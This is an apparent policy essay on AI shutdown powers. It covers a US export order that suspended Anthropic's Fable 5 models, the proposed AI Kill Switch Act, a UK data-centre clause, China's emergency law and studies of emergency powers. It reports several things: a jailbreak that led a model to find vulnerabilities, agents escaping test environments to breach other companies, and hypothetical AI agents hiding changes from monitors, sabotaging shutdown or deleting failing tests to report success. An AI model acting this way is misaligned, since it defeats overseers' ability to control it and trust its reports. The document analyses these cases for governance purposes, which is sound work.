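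Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that builds software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, filed the only known lawsuit against the order during those 18 days. It sued in Washington on June 23 and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential," according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The controls ended a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted a judge to undo. The importers who challenged the 2025 tariffs waited much longer than that for a first ruling, even though their case moved quickly. An AI shutdown order can therefore take effect and end before any judge decides whether it was legal.

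Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It had confidentially filed to go public, so it probably preferred a quick settlement to a legal victory months later.

### What an "is informed" letter does

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The bureau does not have to publish the letter or consult anyone outside the government first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often as a first step toward a public rule. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, received some in 2025. Those letters concerned sales to China, whereas this one covered every foreign person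 in the world.

Lutnick cited two provisions. One is a regulation that lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user in certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation fits the stated worry, but it is hard to see how it justifies a ban on Canadians.

The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act on "emerging and foundational technologies," which the department had never used before, according to an export control expert Reuters consulted. In that sense it worked like a standby power. The section allows "interim controls," such as telling a person that a license is required. But it allows them for technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period.

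Nobody has pointed to such a process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had no interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that "is informed" letters, unlike license applications, do not require sign-off from other departments. That may be right about licenses, but it does not explain how the government had identified the technology. Commerce could reply that interim controls would be useless if it had to invite comments before every one. That would be a sensible argument for changing the statute, but it is hard to base on the current wording.

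### Whether using a model is an "export"

A larger problem for the government is that people who use Fable 5 never receive its weights. They send a question over the internet, and Anthropic's computers run the model and send back an answer.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that an export control might cover.

Export law applies most clearly to the models' weights. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Commerce could probably use this rule to stop Anthropic's foreign employees from handling the weights. This would not affect ordinary users, but the company might lose some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem.

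The model's answers might also count as "technology", which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers or any controlled item they would help someone make.

The order restricted access to the running model, and the government's position is weakest on this point. The bureau told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That January, the House had passed a Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary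 if the bureau already had that power.

The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use Fable 5 for distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of another model's answers. The laboratory might acquire some of Fable 5's abilities this way without seeing the weights, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument unconvincing. With much effort, engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The bureau has also said that merely potential access to technology does not count as one.

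Rozenshtein called the legal basis "facially plausible" before the letter's text was public. Now that it is, the order looks legally vulnerable, at least as it applied to ordinary customers. After the Supreme Court's strict reading of IEEPA in the tariff case, the government would have had to persuade judges that using a model to answer a question counts as exporting the model.

### The order and the five design choices

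The five design choices set out at the start also apply to this order, although it was not strictly an emergency power. The National Emergencies Act, despite its weaknesses, would have imposed more limits.

| Choice | The June 12 order | A declared emergency under IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The commerce secretary, in a private letter | The president, in a public declaration |
| Who must consent | Nobody | Nobody |
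| If nobody acts | It continues until the department changes or withdraws it | It lapses after a year unless the president renews it |
| What it unlocks | A license requirement for every foreign national, whatever the country or purpose | Controls on property and transactions with a foreign interest |
| Who can review it | Courts, without the usual law on reviewing agencies; Congress receives reports | Courts can decide whether the law permits the measure; Congress can vote to end the emergency, subject to a veto |

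Another section of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally challenge a federal agency. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or, as Legion argued, that they went beyond what the statute allows. But a company would have more trouble arguing that the decision was unreasonable on the evidence, which is the objection that matters most in a dispute about danger.

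Congress had little part in this. The department has to report on its use of the emerging technology section every 180 days, so an 18-day order can begin and end between reports. The bills that would make national emergencies lapse after 30 days would not have limited this order either, because they apply only to declared emergencies and the order would have ended sooner anyway.

### Two accounts of the danger

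The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a "jailbreak," a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and Fable 5 had then identified several software vulnerabilities.

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, gave the fullest version of the government's case. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the government issued the order reluctantly as a last resort. In its letter, the government warned that the models could end up with foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

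Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known. It said no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. It also argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that the government's standard would therefore stop nearly all new releases.

The public evidence mostly favors Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic's position in an open letter. Anthropic also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Kessler had named the same center when a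 member of Congress asked who assessed the risk.

But much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake. The company's first statement also left out that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic acknowledged on June 30. Anthropic said every other model it tested could do the same, including much weaker ones. That makes the finding less alarming, though readers of the first statement would have wanted to know about it.

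Anthropic also fixed the problem within 18 days by training a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it refused harmless requests more often. If Sacks was right that officials had asked for a fix first, Anthropic could have avoided the order by agreeing to one. But the timing is unclear. The person close to the company who spoke to Reuters appears to date the government's first contact to the Friday of the letter, which would have left only hours for officials to ask for a fix and Anthropic to refuse.

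Officials may also have had secret evidence. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue. If true, the report would explain the letter's focus on foreign intelligence much better than the jailbreak does.

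A disagreement about the right test underlies the factual dispute. Anthropic's argument assumes that the government should restrict a model only if it adds to what an attacker can already do. Hoefer contrasts this with a test based only on whether a model has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. The second test is easier to apply, and it has some merit because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But a government that used it would have to explain why it restricted Fable 5 and left comparable models alone.

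### The Pentagon blacklist and the suspicion of retaliation

Critics said the government had singled out Anthropic because the company had spent months arguing with the Defense Department over the military's use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials insisted that it be available for every lawful military purpose. In February the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label that restricts a supplier's government business.

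Anthropic sued on March 9 in a federal court in California (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*) and filed a separate challenge with an appeals court in Washington. Dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google supported their competitor in a letter to the court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. They wrote that current AI systems could not safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. Anthropic was still fighting the designation when Lutnick's letter arrived.

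Hegseth then welcomed the export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out of its building "forever." This statement damaged the government most because it openly connected the two disputes. The administration reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

The administration said it had acted only because of the danger. When a member of the House committee asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the jailbreak with the White House, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk of spreading the model. Some of what happened supports him. The government allowed the models back online in less than three weeks, which suggests it was not trying to ruin the company. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only developer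 it worried about. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties after a launch that officials had reportedly approved.

No public evidence proves that the order was retaliation. The officials involved may have had different motives, and a real security concern may have reached people who were already inclined to think the worst of Anthropic. The government could have removed much of the suspicion by publishing a standard and showing that Fable 5 failed it. Without a published standard, outsiders had no good way to tell a justified order from a vindictive one. That uncertainty hurts even a government acting in good faith, because companies and foreign allies will be slower to believe its next warning.

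### Other laws that could reach AI companies

Export controls were one of several existing tools. None of the others clearly lets a president switch off an AI system, but a president could use any of them to put pressure on the company that runs it.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders, and offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production. A president can use its main powers without declaring an emergency. In an AI crisis, the government might use it to claim computing capacity for defensive work. The Act is poorly suited to stopping a model because it exists mainly to increase industrial production.

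In October 2023, President Biden also used the Act, in an executive order that made developers of certain powerful models report their safety tests, development plans and details of their model weights, even if they had no government contracts. The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*, an opinion article by two critics at a free-market advocacy group, called this an abuse of a war powers law and said such broad oversight needed a vote in Congress. The critics also worried that the reports would give foreign hackers a list of targets. Their point about Congress is a good one, and it applies at least as strongly to the June 2026 order, which took a product away, while Biden's only demanded information. The reporting duties also depended on who was president, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

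IEEPA, the sanctions law, could have supported a similar ban on foreign users. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, and Trump could have declared a new emergency or tried to use one from 2019 about foreign threats to American information technology. But the 2019 emergency concerned technology coming into the country. IEEPA also has an exception for "informational materials," which was meant to protect the exchange of ideas across borders and might cover a chatbot's answers. Harvard Law Review treats this exception as a disadvantage of IEEPA compared with export controls. The difference may be smaller, because the emerging technology section that Lutnick cited forbids controls on anything on IEEPA's list of exceptions. Legion raised the informational materials argument in its complaint.

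IEEPA also requires a foreign interest in the property or transaction, so it would be of little use against an American company that had lost control of its system in the United States.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the bluntest of these laws, lets the government close or take over radio stations and other transmitting devices if the president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. The president can also close wire communication facilities or have the government run them, but only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The wire powers end six months after the war or threat does. The law also lets Congress end them sooner by concurrent resolution, but that provision has probably had no legal force since *Chadha*.

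The law's drafters were thinking of telephone and telegraph lines. Whether a data center counts as a facility for wire communication is untested. A president who cut the center's connections could make a model there unreachable and stop it from copying itself over the network, but the model would still be running inside the building. The order might also cut off hospitals, banks and everyone else on the same lines.

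### Speed without a standard

Anthropic took its models down within hours of receiving the June order, the kind of speed Wasil and colleagues wanted.

Part of that speed was accidental. The order led to a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. A company that could do so reliably could have obeyed the same order and kept the models running for every American user. The order also did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using the models internally. If the danger had been a system acting on its own, an export control would have been close to useless, since it limits who may have access but does not restrict what the system does. The order also took a defensive tool away from the people protecting important networks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that allies' cyber capabilities suffered too.

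Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. That executive order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) asks how voluntary such reviews are after what happened to Anthropic, which had cooperated. Kessler largely answered this in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary route.

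Members of Congress had to ask for explanations after the fact. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide. A law written in advance would have settled the last two questions. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy in private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

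Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a similar system days before the letter, with outside assessments and protection against political favoritism.

Anthropic reached a private agreement with the government on June 30. The detailed terms of the company's commitments are not public, and the government decides whether it has kept them. Officials can threaten to bring the controls back without publishing a reason, and Anthropic is likely to take the threat seriously because it has already lost its best product for 18 days. This gives the executive open-ended influence over how Anthropic designs and releases future models, without a legislative vote.

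## Bills and plans for AI shutdown powers in the US, the UK and China

In June, the Commerce Department used an export rule to take two Anthropic models offline. Six weeks later, US House members Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would let the government order an AI shutdown directly. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), they complained that the department had "to awkwardly use an export law." Meanwhile, British legislators were trying to add a similar power to a cybersecurity bill, and China had begun to include AI in its emergency planning.

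### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the shutdown power to the secretary of homeland security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A start-up's first model, however dangerous, would therefore be exempt until it had earned that much in a calendar year. The secretary would update these definitions every year by rule, so a later secretary could widen or narrow the law's scope considerably without asking Congress.

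The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- There is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
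- There is a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the first kind requires any harm. This is partly justified, because a law that waited for ten deaths would be little use against a system that was quietly escaping its overseers. But the definition of loss of control is broad enough to include a coding agent that deletes a failing test so it can report success, since the agent is pursuing a goal nobody intended. Large developers would probably have incidents like this regularly, and the secretary could then choose which company to act against. That discretion is a serious weakness after the dispute over whether the June order was retaliation.

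The wording on sabotage is also loose, since it does not require the interference to come from the AI system. A company might cause a covered incident if its engineers delayed a shutdown.

### From throttling to shutdown

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Neither could block the order, and the same president appoints all three officials.

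The order must be proportionate to the incident. The bill also describes a series of steps, from slowing the system down or limiting its computing power, to disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, and finally shutting it down. Customers could move to a backup or an earlier version. But the secretary has to consider these steps, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, only when writing general rules about what companies must be able to do. In an emergency, only the bill's proportionality requirement would stop a secretary from ordering a full shutdown without trying the lesser steps first.

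One permitted measure would let the secretary order a company to cut off an account or user that the secretary has identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. An incident has to occur first, but the bill does not explicitly require the user to have been involved in it. A court might infer that requirement from the proportionality rule, but stating it in the bill would be safer, because a government could otherwise use an unrelated malfunction to cut off a critic.

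A company that receives an order would have to obey it as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity logs, tell its users as far as it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department could then inspect the company's premises. But the bill would not let the government take or use the system, which is one of the bill's best features.

The company would have 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the petition was pending. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Customers could not use either route, so a firm like Legion, which sued over the June order, would need another legal basis to sue.

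Penalties run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company near the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger penalty would ruin it. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in over $20 million a day, and might lose more by obeying the order than by paying the penalty. The attorney general could still ask a court to enforce the order.

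The bill also excuses a company for a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this could excuse a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency.

### Missing limits

The bill provides for a report to Congress after every order, explaining what happened and what the secretary did. It sets no deadline for the report and does not require anyone to publish it.

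The bill puts no time limit on an order, sets no expiry date for the power itself, and gives Congress no vote on either. It also has no test for when the secretary must lift an order. An order would therefore continue until the secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it, whereas even the National Emergencies Act requires a president to renew an emergency every year. The bill provides no compensation for a company that the government shuts down by mistake.

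In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. If that fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but their prospects may be better then, since House Democrats will have a majority and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. Voters who support that requirement may be less sure about letting a cabinet secretary order a shutdown.

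### The breach that might not count

On July 21, two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the company Hugging Face. The agent had escaped from the test environment of an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented," according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

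The bill might not cover this incident, although its sponsors say it does. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agent got out. OpenAI could answer that this was still "other structured testing," which the bill does not define. Broadband Breakfast also points out that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill targets systems that companies offer to others.

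The sponsors also cite the June order, but the bill fits that case no better. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing the model, and there is no public evidence that it led to deaths or large losses. The secretary would therefore have struggled to identify a covered incident.

Timing may explain the mismatch. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the breach probably influenced when the sponsors introduced the bill more than what they put in it.

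Some exclusion for testing is justified because testers try to make models misbehave, and developers might test less if every success gave the government grounds for a shutdown. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) notes. A law that leaves these cases out would miss the clearest examples so far of AI systems getting out of control. The sponsors could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects any computer outside the test.

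### The UK's "last-resort powers"

The British proposal began as new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled it with the support of seven other Labour members, two Conservatives, a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and an independent.

The clause would allow ministers to make regulations giving the secretary of state the power to shut down a data center or an AI system running in one. The power would not exist at the start of a crisis unless ministers had already made those regulations.

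*Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) sets conditions for a shutdown. The secretary of state must have reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a "catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services.

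This trigger is narrower than the American one and better drafted in two respects. It requires a risk of grave harm, so an agent that cheats on a coding task would not qualify. It also applies whether the AI system acted by itself or on someone's instructions, and officials may not know which in the first hours.

The regulations must require data centers to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain secure communications with the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data center would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before it could reopen. The American bill requires companies to have a shutdown mechanism but does not require exercises, so a company might first test its mechanism fully in a real emergency.

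The clause is weaker on oversight. Within seven days of a shutdown, the secretary of state would have to send Parliament a report explaining why it was ordered and try to arrange a debate in each house. The clause requires no vote and sets no time limit on a shutdown.

The High Court could confirm, change or cancel a measure and order compensation. Oddly, this right of challenge applies when the government acts against a data center for breaking rules on matters such as equipment and drills, but not when it uses the main shutdown power, so an operator that had followed every rule would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. The enforcement powers are also very wide. Ministers could close a building if they reasonably believed its operator "may be about to" commit an offense, and missing a drill could be an offense. A minister could therefore close a data center without meeting the three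 conditions.

The clause could also weaken an existing safeguard. Ministers cannot use the stricter Civil Contingencies Act if another law will do, so a shutdown power that needs no vote would give them another reason not to use the Act.

### The government's refusal and its own amendments

MPs discussed the clause on June 16, four days after the US order against Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited that order as a reason to worry about foreign control of technology that Britain depends on (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). MPs voted on other amendments but not on Sobel's, and then passed the bill.

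Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the House of Lords. According to ITPro, he called emergency powers over AI systems and data centers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system.

The government rejected the proposal in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which repeats a BBC report. The argument is strong for models that run in American data centers, since a hostile system abroad could still attack British networks. It is weaker for a system running near London, if switching it off would end or at least slow the attack. By the same reasoning, every country except the United States and perhaps China could also decline to prepare.

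Some British companies worry instead about a shutdown imposed from abroad. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Proton in which 74 percent of respondents feared losing access to services, in the context of a possible US government cutoff of cloud services.

The government did propose other strong powers. Its amendments, in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's goods or services if there is a risk to national security. Those goods or services would plausibly include an AI model, in which case ministers could order hospitals, banks and power companies to disconnect it and keep the order secret.

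Parliament would normally vote in advance on which kinds of organization could receive these directions. In urgent cases ministers could name them first by regulation, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both houses approved them. The pandemic lockdowns in England had the same deadline, but this vote would not cover the directions themselves. If the regulations lapsed, anything already done under them would remain valid, and ministers could make new regulations. A government that saw no point in a public kill switch could therefore use these directions to remove a model more quietly from the most important services.

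On October 19 the government tabled another amendment, this one about information. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it is meant to help officials understand how AI-related cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed regulations and a consultation would follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion article, describes it as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. The law could cover a foreign developer if a British power company or data center relied on its model.

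It makes sense to put this power into ordinary law instead of an emergency law, but Smith's complaint about the process is fair. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for major changes, which left about one day of debate for what may be Britain's first general power over AI developers.

### China's four phases

China's 2007 Emergency Response Law, last revised in 2024, divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. A national emergency plan published in February 2025 extended this system to AI by naming AI security among the risks officials should prepare for.

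For AI, prevention would include the safety checks that regulators already require before a company offers a chatbot to the public. In the monitoring phase, companies and agencies would watch for incidents and report them upward. During the response, officials could order a company to suspend its service. China's cybersecurity law also lets the State Council, the central government's cabinet, approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area. Recovery covers repairs and an investigation.

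No independent legislature has to agree to any of this. Governments report their emergency decisions to the standing committee of the people's congress at their level, but the Communist Party controls both bodies. The constitution reserves a formal state of emergency across the country or a whole province for the national legislature's standing committee. But China locked down entire cities during COVID-19 without declaring one, because its officials, like those in South Africa and Britain, had another law that was easier to use.

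China's system has advantages in a fast-moving AI crisis. It covers preparation as well as response, and no court or opposition party is likely to delay an order. But it depends on officials passing bad news upward, and they may have reasons not to. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. An engineer who reported that a favored company's model was deceiving its testers might meet the same reaction, and would have no independent legislator or court to turn to.

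### Blocking a model before it exists

The American and British proposals deal with AI systems that are already running. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed letting the government act earlier by blocking risky training. Leading developers would also have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. They would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

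Training a large model takes weeks or months, so there is usually time for a hearing or even a vote before training ends. The case for letting the executive act alone is therefore much weaker than in a live emergency. Evidence would be a problem, however, because officials would be predicting what an unfinished model might do, and a wrongly blocked company could never prove that its model would have been safe.

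David Sacks, who had defended the June order against Anthropic, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December, meaning that established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion has some basis, since the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. But a power to block the riskiest training would probably affect the leading developers first. The objection is also hard to reconcile with a defense of the June order, because the alternative to written rules has so far been private letters to individual companies.

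### The designs compared

| Choice | AI Kill Switch Act | UK new clause 12 | China's emergency system | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of state, once regulations exist | The government at the relevant level, up to the State Council | The government, helped by assessments and outside tests |
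| Who must consent | Nobody | Nobody; Parliament gets a report and probably a debate | No independent body | Depends on the law Congress writes |
| If nobody acts | The order continues | The shutdown continues, and reopening requires a review of the incident | Measures continue until officials end them | The wait ends after perhaps 60 to 90 days; the length of a block depends on the law |
| What it unlocks | Slowing, restricting or shutting down a system; cutting off users | Shutting down an AI system or a whole data center | Suspending services, restricting networks and other broad measures | Blocking risky training |
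| Who can review it | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | Courts, with a special High Court route only for enforcement action | Mainly higher officials and the party | Depends on the law Congress writes |

None of the three detailed designs requires legislative approval to start or continue a shutdown. In this respect, all three are looser than Ackerman's model, the French state of emergency and South Africa's section 37.

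### One incident under two laws

Suppose the American bill and the British clause had both become law unchanged, and British ministers had made the necessary regulations. A US company's AI agent, hosted in data centers in Virginia and near London, helps electricity companies in both countries run their networks. One night an engineer at the AI company notices that some copies of the agent have new permissions and that someone or something has hidden the change from the monitoring software. The power is still on. The engineer cannot tell whether the agent did this on its own or a hacker is directing it.

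| Time since discovery | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | If the agent acted by itself, this is a covered incident. The company has 15 days to report it. | The clause has no duty to report before a shutdown. |
| Hour 12 | A power company calls the government. The secretary consults the two other officials. | The secretary of state decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption. |
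| Hour 14 | The secretary orders a shutdown. | The secretary of state orders a shutdown of the agent or of the whole data center. |
| Hour 62 | The company's time to petition the secretary runs out. The agent stays off. | The shutdown continues. |
| Hour 182 | The secretary's time to answer a last-minute petition runs out. Silence means no. | The report to Parliament is due. |
| 60 days after the order | The company's time to go to court runs out. | Parliament may have held a debate, but has no vote. |

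The first danger is delay. An American company could wait two weeks to report a problem and still meet the deadline, but Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development within 48 hours of the first warning signs. In this example, the government learns of the problem in time only because a customer calls.

At hour 12 the American secretary may not have the authority to act. If a hacker changed the permissions, the agent has hidden nothing and might not be pursuing a goal of its own, so there might be no covered incident until the damage reaches $100 million. The secretary would either wait or stretch the definition, depending on how cautious they were. The threat to the grid would be the same whoever changed the permissions, and the British minister could act in either case.

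The shutdown at hour 14 could go wrong too. An American order to stop the model would probably reach the copies near London, and British power companies would lose the agent without their government having a say. After a British order, the copies in Virginia could still serve British customers. If the minister closed the whole data center, hospitals and banks that kept their records there would also go offline. In either country, power companies that depended on the agent might find it hard to run the grid without it.

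If investigators found a stolen password on the fifth day and the company blocked the hacker, the American secretary would have no duty to lift the order. The secretary might keep the agent off for another month out of caution, or might abuse the order by demanding that the company first change how its chatbot answers questions about the president. The company could sue, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, and each day offline would push the company toward a private deal like the one Anthropic made in June.

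A British minister could do something similar by finding fault with the review that must come before reopening. By then, Members of Parliament would at least have the government's reasons and could ask about them in public, but they could end the shutdown only by changing the law.

If the agent had instead been an unreleased model that escaped during the company's own tests, as in the attack on Hugging Face, the American secretary would probably have had no power over it. The British minister would have had none either, because the clause covers only systems available to the public or to essential services.

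## What the cases share and what cross-country studies add

The AI shutdown designs require no legislative vote. How much that matters depends partly on what effect votes, expiry dates and courts had in earlier emergencies.

| Safeguard | Ended or narrowed an emergency | Failed to |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | UK Coronavirus Act, 2022; Hungary, May 2026 | Germany's Enabling Act; US emergencies that presidents renew each year; US export controls, which continued under another law |
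| Vote needed to continue | US phone records program, 2015; French police searches, for two months in 2016 | India, 1975; Hungary, 2020 to 2025 |
| Legislature's power to cancel | South Korea, 2024; US COVID-19 emergency, 2023 | Germany, 1930; US border emergency, 2019 |
| Courts | US tariffs, 2026; removal of South Korea's president, 2025 | India, 1976; South Africa's state of disaster |
| Public resistance and reluctant soldiers | South Korea's parliament, 2024 | South Korea's election commission, the same night |
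| Election | India, 1977; US border emergency, 2021; Hungary, 2026 | Germany, March 1933 |

Expiry dates and votes mostly ended powers that the government no longer needed much. The clearest exception is South Korea, where the opposition held a majority and the president had no veto. Elsewhere, the government usually controlled the legislature or could override it.

Courts stopped particular measures more often than they ended emergencies. The US tariff emergencies, for example, outlasted the ruling against the tariffs. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* points out that the Supreme Court left open whether a president could use the same law for embargoes or quotas. The foundation is an advocacy group that wants a weaker presidency, but it is right that a president loses little by trying.

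Elections removed three governments that their legislatures had been unable or unwilling to stop, but this was slow. Indians waited 21 months, and Hungarians about six years.

These cases are a poor sample of emergencies in general. People remember them because a government abused its powers or was stopped from doing so, whereas a routine emergency after a flood attracts little attention abroad. To learn how often emergencies lead to abuse, researchers have to count the routine ones too.

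### Emergencies and democratic decline

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), a study of sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

The two had described an earlier version of the analysis in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They compared two lists of declared emergencies with data from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which asks more than 3,000 experts to rate countries' institutions. The data showed 54 substantial democratic declines. After allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality, the two estimated that the risk of decline was 59 percent higher under a declared emergency.

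The estimate rose from 59 to 75 percent between versions, although both versions covered the same years. The two estimates point in the same direction, but neither is precise.

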